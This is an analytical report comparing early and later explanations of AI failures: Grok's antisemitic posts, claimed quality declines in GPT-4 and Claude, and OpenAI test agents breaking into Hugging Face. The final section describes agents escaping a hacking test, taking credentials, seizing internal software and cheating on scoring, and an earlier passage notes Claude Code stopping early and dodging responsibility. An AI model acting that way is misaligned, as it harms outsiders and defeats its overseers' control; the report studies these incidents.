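The Forward reported that Grok wrote on 8 July that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", and warned that this might be only a plausible guess. That evening Grok called its posts an error from "an earlier model iteration". After xAI published its own explanation, Grok attributed the posts to a bug in old code, which matched xAI's account but could have been copied from it. Grok had given three different causes in less than a week.

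Grok's description of the February instruction was correct, probably because the system prompt was part of its input. In May its replies described an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". That would fit its behaviour, but xAI never published the wording, so nobody outside the company can check it. Prompts don't normally record what engineers changed or why, so in July Grok had no reliable source for that information.

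xAI's staff also use the @grok account for official statements, which makes it harder to tell who is speaking. Czopek attributed to Grok a post about "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" that somebody at the company presumably wrote.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted most of it. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces more of the text. According to xAI, the failure happened in this order:

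1. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that does its work before the model writes a reply.
2. The update brought obsolete code back into use, and this code added a set of old instructions to the text the model received.
3. Some of these instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. In a thread with extremist posts, it therefore tended to write more of the same.
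4. Staff noticed the problem the next morning and disabled @grok at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update.
5. They ran *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones cause the fault, and identified three lines.

The first instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to answer "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI deleted the whole set of instructions and reran simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

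xAI published all this within four days, so it is an early explanation as well as a postmortem, and no outside investigator seems to have published a later one to compare it with.

### Checking xAI's account

Something specific to @grok, the public version of Grok, is a more likely trigger for the posts than new training that changed the model's whole character. The best outside support comes from Mowshowitz, who wrote that, by all reports at that point, only the public version had gone wrong. Such training should have changed the private version too, unless xAI was running a different model there.

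The unprompted posts are harder to explain. The person who asked about the screenshot made an ordinary request, and the fake account's post attacked white children, not Jews. Copying the thread's tone might produce anger, but it wouldn't obviously produce a remark about a Jewish surname. The line about giving offence, which has nothing to do with echoing users, could have contributed. Mowshowitz also warned that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot can't prove that a reply was unprompted.

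Some of the offending replies may have come before the update. According to Mowshowitz, Grok was claiming that Jewish executives put "subversive" themes into Hollywood films before it praised Hitler. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about Grok's politics less than nine hours after the update and linked them to the published prompt. If any of these replies came before 11 PM on 7 July, the old instructions can't have caused them. The weekend's other changes, including the deletion of the warnings about posts on X, could have caused them, but xAI's account doesn't address those changes.

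xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the May incident so that outsiders could check for this kind of problem. But the obsolete code added its instructions separately, and they apparently never appeared on GitHub. People searched the published prompt, found a suspicious line and blamed it. The company later put a similar line back. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still permits politically incorrect claims if they have "empirical evidence". Grok's return without a similar outbreak suggests that the line alone was not enough, though xAI had changed other things by then and had released a new model, Grok 4.

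The claim that the cause was "independent" of the model could mean only that the update left the model unchanged, which is plausible. It could also mean that the model was not part of the problem, which the ablations can't establish. Let $h(m, I)$ be the share of extremist replies when model $m$ receives instructions $I$ and a fixed set of threads. Removing a line $\ell$ measures

$$\Delta_\ell = h(m, I) - h(m, I \setminus \{\ell\})$$

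A large $\Delta_\ell$ shows that the line matters for that model. To show that the choice of model made no difference, xAI would have had to give other models the same instructions and threads and find a similar share of extremist replies. It published no such comparison and no figures for Grok.

The word "deprecated" also implies that xAI had used these instructions before. If they caused no such trouble then, something else must have changed since, perhaps the model.

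Musk blamed the model that weekend. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. His post and xAI's statement could both be right if the old instructions triggered Grok's posts and its training made it susceptible. But someone who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, according to Futurism. That person thought the version on X lacked some basic controls that companies usually add in post-training.

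The Decoder called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and attributed the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. This claim about company decisions could be true even if xAI's account of the old code is accurate, because somebody at xAI presumably wrote the instructions in it.

The closest thing to a reproduction is a New York Times analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had published at different times, and found that changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right. This is good evidence that a few lines of instructions can alter Grok's political answers. But survey questions are very different from a hostile thread on X, so the test can't show whether the restored instructions would make Grok praise Hitler.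 Anyone with access to the same model could have given it those instructions and the "Steinberg" thread, but nobody seems to have published the result.

xAI's account is therefore unresolved, though it is the likeliest explanation of the sudden outbreak. If it is right, the theory about the politically incorrect line is partly confirmed, because the fault lay in the instructions but in different lines. The reader who suspected that posts from X were steering Grok was partly right too. Musk's remark about compliance is partly confirmed, since users did bait the chatbot with leading questions, as they had baited Tay, but the "Steinberg" reply needed no baiting. The fine-tuning theory is unresolved, with the private version's normal behaviour counting against it as the trigger. Grok could hardly have known Nazi slogans without meeting them in its training data, but whether that data was unusually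 bad is unresolved as well.

### MechaHitler as a surname

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and it soon had problems too. It sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname, and it often looked up what Musk had written when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject.

In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025) on 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about the previous week's posts. xAI also said that when someone asked what Grok 4 thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, and then searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match them.

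Outsiders could check the part about Musk because Grok 4 displayed its searches. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) had reported those searches on 11 July and noted that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk. This confirms that the searches shaped the answers. It is less clear why the model tied its answers so closely to its owner's views, since training could have taught it to do so whether or not anyone intended it.

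The surname explanation is plausible, and it describes the same feedback loop that led Google's search engine to repeat its advice about glue, but the evidence for it is mainly xAI's own account. The company edited the prompt to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to base its answers on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also promised to fix the underlying model, which suggests that it did not think new instructions would be enough.

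### A letter from Congress and a lawsuit

xAI wrote that it tests each new model and then the complete @grok system before release. It didn't say whether the update of 7 July had gone through those tests. The members of Congress asked about this in their letter of 21 July. They wanted to know whether xAI had followed its usual process for the July release, whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism, and what checks it had added after May. Outsiders had little else to go on, because xAI had released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

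Some evidence about the company's decisions comes from a wrongful-discharge suit brought in June 2026 by Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position. According to Reuters' account in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for Grok. Kim also says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety.

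Kim was at xAI during all three failures, and his allegations support the view that the company neglected testing. But he is seeking damages, and Reuters reports no claim by him about the old code or the July posts. If the court makes xAI hand over its release records, they could show whether anyone tested the update before it went live.

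## Complaints that models had been made worse, 2023 to 2026

Regular users become convinced that a chatbot or coding tool has got worse, and the company replies that it has changed nothing, or nothing that matters. The two sides disagree about whether anything failed, whereas in the Grok case people disputed only why it had praised Hitler. The decline also has no obvious first day, so the early explanations arrive over weeks.

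These complaints usually combine three claims: that the output got worse, that the company changed the model itself, and that it made the product worse on purpose, typically to save money. People easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. For example, a bug in the serving software can make a model's output worse even when its weights haven't changed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

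By July 2023, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. According to a widespread rumour, OpenAI had degraded the model to save computing time and money, which the company denied. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there.

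That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove a decline. OpenAI offered programmers dated versions of GPT-4 from March and June, and the researchers put the same questions to both. In the first version of the paper, the June model did much worse at recognising prime numbers, and much less of its code ran as written. Futurism presented the study as evidence against OpenAI's insistence that its models were improving.

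Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the prime-number test was seriously flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, that change looks like a collapse in ability.

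They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The first pass of training sets the capabilities and is too expensive to repeat, but regular post-training can change the behaviour a great deal. A prompt that someone relies on can therefore stop working even though the model could still do the task if asked another way.

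Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June result fits what Narayanan and Kapoor had found, but the March result seems too high to come from guessing.

The choice of composites may explain this. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30. The revised study drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. Its match with the March score may be a coincidence, but it shows that a program could reach that score with very little arithmetic.

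The clearer change was in how well GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt told it to think step by step. The March model's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June model's averaged about four, roughly the length of a one-word answer such as "No". Without the step-by-step instruction, the March model scored only 59.6%. The instruction made almost no difference to the June model, which did not follow it.

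Similarly, in the code test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June model put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March. The test had only 50 problems, so this improvement could be partly luck. GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to write only code, which was enough to break other people's software, but there is no sign that it had become worse at programming.

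The complaint that GPT-4 got worse is partly confirmed. The model followed some instructions less reliably but did better on other tasks, and study co-author James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether a model is getting better or worse. The claim that OpenAI changed the model is confirmed, since the June version was a different one. The claim that OpenAI degraded it deliberately is unresolved. The study contains no evidence for this, and co-author Matei Zaharia confirmed that they weren't suggesting it.

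Willison's novelty theory is unresolved too, because nobody measured how people's expectations had changed. It could explain any complaints made before the June version existed.

### ChatGPT's winter break

In December 2023 people complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to complete tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported OpenAI's reply that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour can be unpredictable. Some users suggested that ChatGPT had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. This is possible because a chatbot's system prompt often includes the date, and any words in the prompt can affect the answer.

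Rob Lynch, who worked at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the theory by telling GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, in some prompts that it was May and in others that it was December. The December answers were shorter, by about 5% according to Semafor. Wccftech covered the result under the headline *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, but CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it.

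A statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, can still be small, and an answer that is 5% shorter is very different from a refusal to do the work. Lynch's test could show that the date affects the length of an answer, but not that the date caused the complaints, some of which began in late November. If the theory were right, the same model would also have recovered by itself in spring. Nobody seems to have checked whether it did, and a fix by OpenAI would have spoiled the comparison.

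The winter-break theory is unresolved and has little evidence behind it. Zou suggested to CIO Dive that the laziness was consistent with the unintended changes in behaviour his team found in July. That explanation is less specific but fits OpenAI's statement.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic faced similar complaints about its Claude 3 models in April 2024. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee, replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) preserved. That may have been true then, but a year later Anthropic found several places where drift could happen.

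By late August 2025 developers were sharing examples of poor answers and broken code from Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported speculation that Anthropic was *throttling* Claude (deliberately providing weaker answers to save computing power) or had quietly changed its models. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) noted that Anthropic had already admitted to a fault that affected two of its Opus models for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two more bugs and said the company would "never intentionally degrade model quality".

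The full postmortem followed on 17 September and described three overlapping bugs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, covers most of the technical detail.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sharply increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

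**Corrupted output.** On 25 August engineers misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code.

**Faulty word selection.** When Claude picks its next token, the software keeps only the likeliest candidates. If $p_{(1)}$ is the probability of the likeliest token, $p_{(2)}$ that of the next, and so on, it keeps the first $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

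$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)} \ge 0.99$$

To save time, the software used an approximate method to find these candidates. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most likely token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "The capital of France is". If the software drops "Paris", it has to pick another word, and the answer will be wrong even though the model's probabilities were right.

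A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug was also erratic, and its effects could depend on whether the engineers' debugging tools were running. Like the kernel bug that made ChatGPT produce nonsense one evening, it was in the arithmetic used to run the model and did not change the weights.

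The notice of 9 September described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. The postmortem disclosed that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Both can be true, because a small risk per session adds up across sessions. If 16% of sessions go to the wrong server, a person who starts two sessions has a 29% chance of at least one being misrouted. At the original rate of 0.8%, reaching the same risk takes more than 40 sessions.

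### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's standard evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because, the company wrote, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). If Claude writes a bad line of code and then corrects it, it can still pass the test, but a developer who watches this happen repeatedly will get a worse impression of the model than the test result suggests.

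Averages also hide faults that affect few requests:

$$\text{fall in average score} = \text{share of requests affected} \times \text{fall in score on those requests}$$

Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 40% when a request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average completion rate falls by about a third of a percentage point, and a test would need roughly 60,000 tasks to distinguish that drop from chance. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 6.4 points and about 160 tasks are enough. But a test that doesn't go through the live routing system will miss the error however many tasks it includes. Anthropic promised afterwards to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

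Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. InfoQ quoted a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought the company had neglected a more basic precaution, since the test it published for the compiler bug only printed its results and couldn't raise an alarm automatically.

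The users' complaint that quality had fallen is confirmed. The throttling theory is contradicted as an explanation of these faults, because a company trying to save money would have no reason to put Thai characters into English answers. This verdict depends on Anthropic's own postmortem, though the postmortem is detailed. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's broader assurance that it never reduces quality because of demand.

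The suspicion that Anthropic had swapped models is harder to judge. The serving software, not a model swap, caused the corrupted output and the faulty word selection. But Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the servers for long inputs ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, people whose requests went to those servers did get a different model, though by accident.

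### How overlapping faults produce contradictory reports

Each fault affected different people and looked different to them:

| Fault | Who could notice it | What they saw | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Users of Sonnet 4, especially in Claude Code | Weaker answers, often for a whole session | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters and syntax errors | 2 September |
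| Faulty word selection | Users of Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Poor word choices that came and went | 4 to 12 September |

In a forum thread among these people, someone might blame the Sonnet 4 servers, and a Haiku user might object that Haiku is worse too. A third person, who uses Sonnet 4 through Amazon's Bedrock service, where misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of requests, might say that everything is fine. On 3 September, an Opus user might report that the trouble is over while a Sonnet user is still having it.

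No specific cause fits all of these reports, so people in the thread tend to settle on one vague enough to fit anything, such as throttling or a secret change of model. A company can throttle only some users, and only at some hours, so no report can count against that explanation.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. One developer could therefore get bad responses all afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing and might reasonably conclude that the developer was writing bad prompts. Anthropic, which had thousands of complaints to look at, called them a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

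### Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code

In March 2026 users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files on a developer's computer. At the start of April someone posted a long analysis on the project's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the author as Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD.

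Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's machine, so Laurenzo had better records than most outsiders get. She analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or changing a file. Claw Times reported the main results. Before an edit, Claude had once read code 6.6 times on average, but now read it only twice. Her team also ran a script that detected when Claude stopped too early, asked for needless permission or avoided responsibility for a problem. The script found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

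Laurenzo also proposed a cause. She reported that the depth of Claude's reasoning had already dropped by about 67% by late February, and linked this to a change that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News that the change affected only the display, and that it removed reasoning from the saved transcripts, which had probably distorted her analysis. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* later concluded that the decline was real but that her explanation went beyond her evidence. Her counts of files read and edited don't depend on the hidden reasoning, so Cherny's objection doesn't affect them.

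Cherny pointed instead to two changes. Since 9 February the model had set how long it thought on each turn, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March the company had also lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. He suggested that people who wanted more thinking raise the setting.

This advice didn't help Laurenzo. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an analysis from 7 April, reports her reply that her team had already been using maximum effort for some time. Cherny then read five transcripts submitted by a user and, again posting as bcherny, gave a different diagnosis. He said the sessions had been set to high effort, but Claude hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts. He blamed adaptive thinking for giving those turns too little reasoning.

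Other measurements gave conflicting results. Marginlab's daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed a normal score around the time Laurenzo's analysis appeared. But Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported his figure and one from another security firm, Veracode, which had found vulnerabilities in 52% of the coding tasks it gave the new Claude Opus 4.7.

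None of these figures is strong evidence. Kennedy's figure combined defects, security problems and completion rates, and nobody can interpret the 47% drop without knowing the method. Veracode's result for the much older Opus 4.1 was 51%, so its tests show almost no change between two different models and don't show whether one product declined in March. A daily benchmark can also stay normal while users have problems, particularly if it consists of short tasks and the fault appears only in long sessions.

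### Anthropic's three causes

On 23 April, about seven weeks after the first of the changes, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three of them:

1. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and had reversed it on 7 April.
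2. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic removed it four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

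The bug that erased Claude's reasoning got through code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions when engineers tried to reproduce it. Many employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing, but the tests were too narrow.

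InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with these causes, but the dates don't support this very well. Her script began catching problems on 8 March, more than two weeks before the bug that erased reasoning, and she published before the instruction about length existed. Only the lower default effort came early enough, and she said her team had overridden it. Some sessions may have run at medium effort anyway, because people had to select the maximum again for each new session. If they didn't, the best candidate is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list as a cause.

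Users on Reddit raised other possibilities. Some had noticed that Claude Code passes certain tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. The postmortem doesn't address this. Another user said the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ took the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script countered five habits at once, so the improvement doesn't show which one mattered.

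### Was it deliberate?

The claim that Claude Code got worse is confirmed. Anthropic contradicts the claim that it changed the underlying model, saying that it changed only the software and instructions around the model. Two weeks before the postmortem, *The Claude Code Nerf* had also said the model was unchanged and placed the fault in a "runtime layer" between the user and the model, where software decides how long the model thinks and how much of the conversation it sees.

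The claim that the company caused the decline on purpose is partly confirmed. Anthropic wrote that its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, in exchange for much shorter waits, and it made medium the default anyway. In the same post, it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is true only if "models" excludes the setting at which most people use them. The other two changes had harmful effects that Anthropic apparently didn't foresee.

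*The Claude Code Nerf* complained that there had been no advance notice, but Anthropic says a message in the program explained the new default. One developer on Hacker News hadn't known about it "until the quality of output nosedived" and estimated the loss at a day's work. The message may have been easy to overlook.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was trying to save money. Cherny had described medium effort as a good balance between intelligence and "latency/cost", and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. *The Claude Code Nerf* added that Laurenzo's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at the prices Amazon charges for Claude, while she was paying $400 for a subscription. Those prices aren't Anthropic's costs, but the gap is so large that heavy users were probably expensive to serve.

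The bug that erased reasoning contradicts the theory that the company was cutting costs. It repeatedly made the system process long conversations from scratch instead of reusing stored work, which a company rationing its computing power would hardly have wanted. Anthropic thinks this is why users reached their limits so quickly. One commenter, however, suspected that the original plan to clear idle sessions was itself a way to cut costs. The theory remains unresolved for the lower default.

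### Users as detectors and as diagnosticians

| Case | Quality fell | The model itself changed | The company did it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Partly confirmed | Confirmed | Unresolved |
| Claude, 2025 | Confirmed | Contradicted for two bugs, unresolved for misrouting | Contradicted |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Confirmed | Contradicted | Partly confirmed |

Users detected both Claude failures before Anthropic's tests did. There were many of them, and between them they tried conditions that no test covered, such as returning to a session after leaving it idle over lunch. Anthropic credited people who had submitted feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

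But people complain about declining quality even when nothing has changed. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that such complaints were constant and that the models mostly stayed the same. A complaint by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse. A sudden rise in complaints, like the one on 29 August 2025, is much better evidence, and so is a record like Laurenzo's count of the same behaviour in the same kind of work over several months.

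Diagnosing these faults required comparisons, and users made few. In 2026 the API was unaffected, so a developer could have shown that the fault was in Claude Code by giving the model the same long task over the API, at high effort and with its reasoning intact. In 2025 developers could have compared Anthropic's own service with Google's Vertex AI, where misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests. A consistent difference would have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's servers rather than the model. That test would have been practical at the end of August, when misrouting was at its peak, but three weeks earlier it would have taken tens of thousands of requests.

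## The Hugging Face break-in, July and August 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, noticed a break-in to its systems. AI agents built on OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test of hacking ability and taken private data and credentials from Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test. As with Claude's faults, outsiders noticed the failure first, before OpenAI knew it was involved.

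The model that did most of this was never on sale, so it wasn't a public product like Tay or Grok. The case is included because the break-in harmed outsiders, and because the changes to the public account are dated, so anyone can compare the versions.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own test

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but didn't know which model was behind them. It suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Both guesses implied that somebody had deliberately used a model to attack.

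The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in during a test called ExploitGym. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said it had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking requests for the test.

This confirms that an AI agent system was responsible and contradicts both guesses about the model. Hugging Face had also noticed that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research, which was close to the truth.

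OpenAI added to its statement on 28 and 29 July, then published a technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The account changed as follows:

| | 16 July | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | An unknown attacker | OpenAI's models, during a test | No change | No change |
| Which models | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model, perhaps among others | The second was a research prototype, never meant for release | Those two, mainly the prototype |
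| First warning signs at OpenAI | Not applicable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | May |
| What OpenAI's staff had seen | Not applicable | Unusual activity, with no date | No change | Unauthorised activity in late May, and alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

OpenAI put its July updates above the original text, which still says "pre-release", so readers can see what it revised. By contrast, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face quietly edited its postmortem to clarify that the agents had compromised only an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and not Modal itself.

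### What OpenAI said about Astra

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The statement doesn't name Astra, the model OpenAI planned to release next. In August, however, OpenAI's technical report disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra had gained administrator access to some of its own systems on 19 July.

The August disclosure and the July sentence are about different events, so the disclosure isn't a retraction. The Astra relative was active in a separate test, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and its target was OpenAI. It wasn't intended for release either, and its post-training differed from Astra's. The July sentence was therefore accurate, though it covered less than a worried reader might have assumed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) treats the two events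 separately.

OpenAI did correct the phrase "pre-release model", which had implied that the model mainly responsible would soon be on sale. It also said in August that two models took part in total. In July its president, Greg Brockman, had stressed to Forlini that the company had mentioned two models but had only said "a combination". OpenAI described the prototype as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol in July and as "comparable in scale" in August. These descriptions don't conflict, because a model can be more capable than another of the same size.

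### What staff had seen before the break-in

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI had caught the break-in. According to the technical report, the 19 July alert was about activity on OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the break-in. Staff made the connection on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. By then they had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

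OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw agents communicating and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, the security team discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. The team repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

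The shorter post explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Its timeline leaves out the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff came across the same behaviour eight days before the leaders did. Someone who read only the post could therefore conclude that the knowledge had stayed with one team since May.

The post also admits a mistake where the technical report does not. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it wrote that they "should have".

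### Cheating, but not for the answers

In July OpenAI said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. Simon Willison repeated this the next day in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), writing that the model broke in to cheat "by stealing the answers".

OpenAI then let investigators from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that by then they already had a way to produce the answers. They seemed mainly to want information about the scoring software, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did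 not improve the agents' scores. The answer-stealing explanation is partly confirmed, because the agents were trying to cheat but seem to have mainly wanted information about the scorer, not the answers, from Hugging Face.

Forlini suggested in late July that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". The reasoning that OpenAI published in August contradicts this. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned its goal of finding a solution. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

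Such passages from the logs are useful evidence even if the agents had no experiences. The models generated text that classed the attack as outside the task, which rules out the idea that they couldn't distinguish Hugging Face from the test. Such passages can also lead people to describe the agents as a society of conspirators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular summary about "secret AI civilizations", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reported Seth's criticism with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

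### What "went rogue" could mean

The German broadcaster DW reported on 22 July that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's statement doesn't use the word "rogue". *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) described models hacking "on essentially their own volition".

The evidence confirms that the models were "rogue" in the sense that no person told them to attack Hugging Face. They were probably also rogue in the sense that they disobeyed their instructions. One agent reasoned that "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", which suggests that the instructions limited the attack to a particular program. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt, so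 nobody outside the company can check its exact wording.

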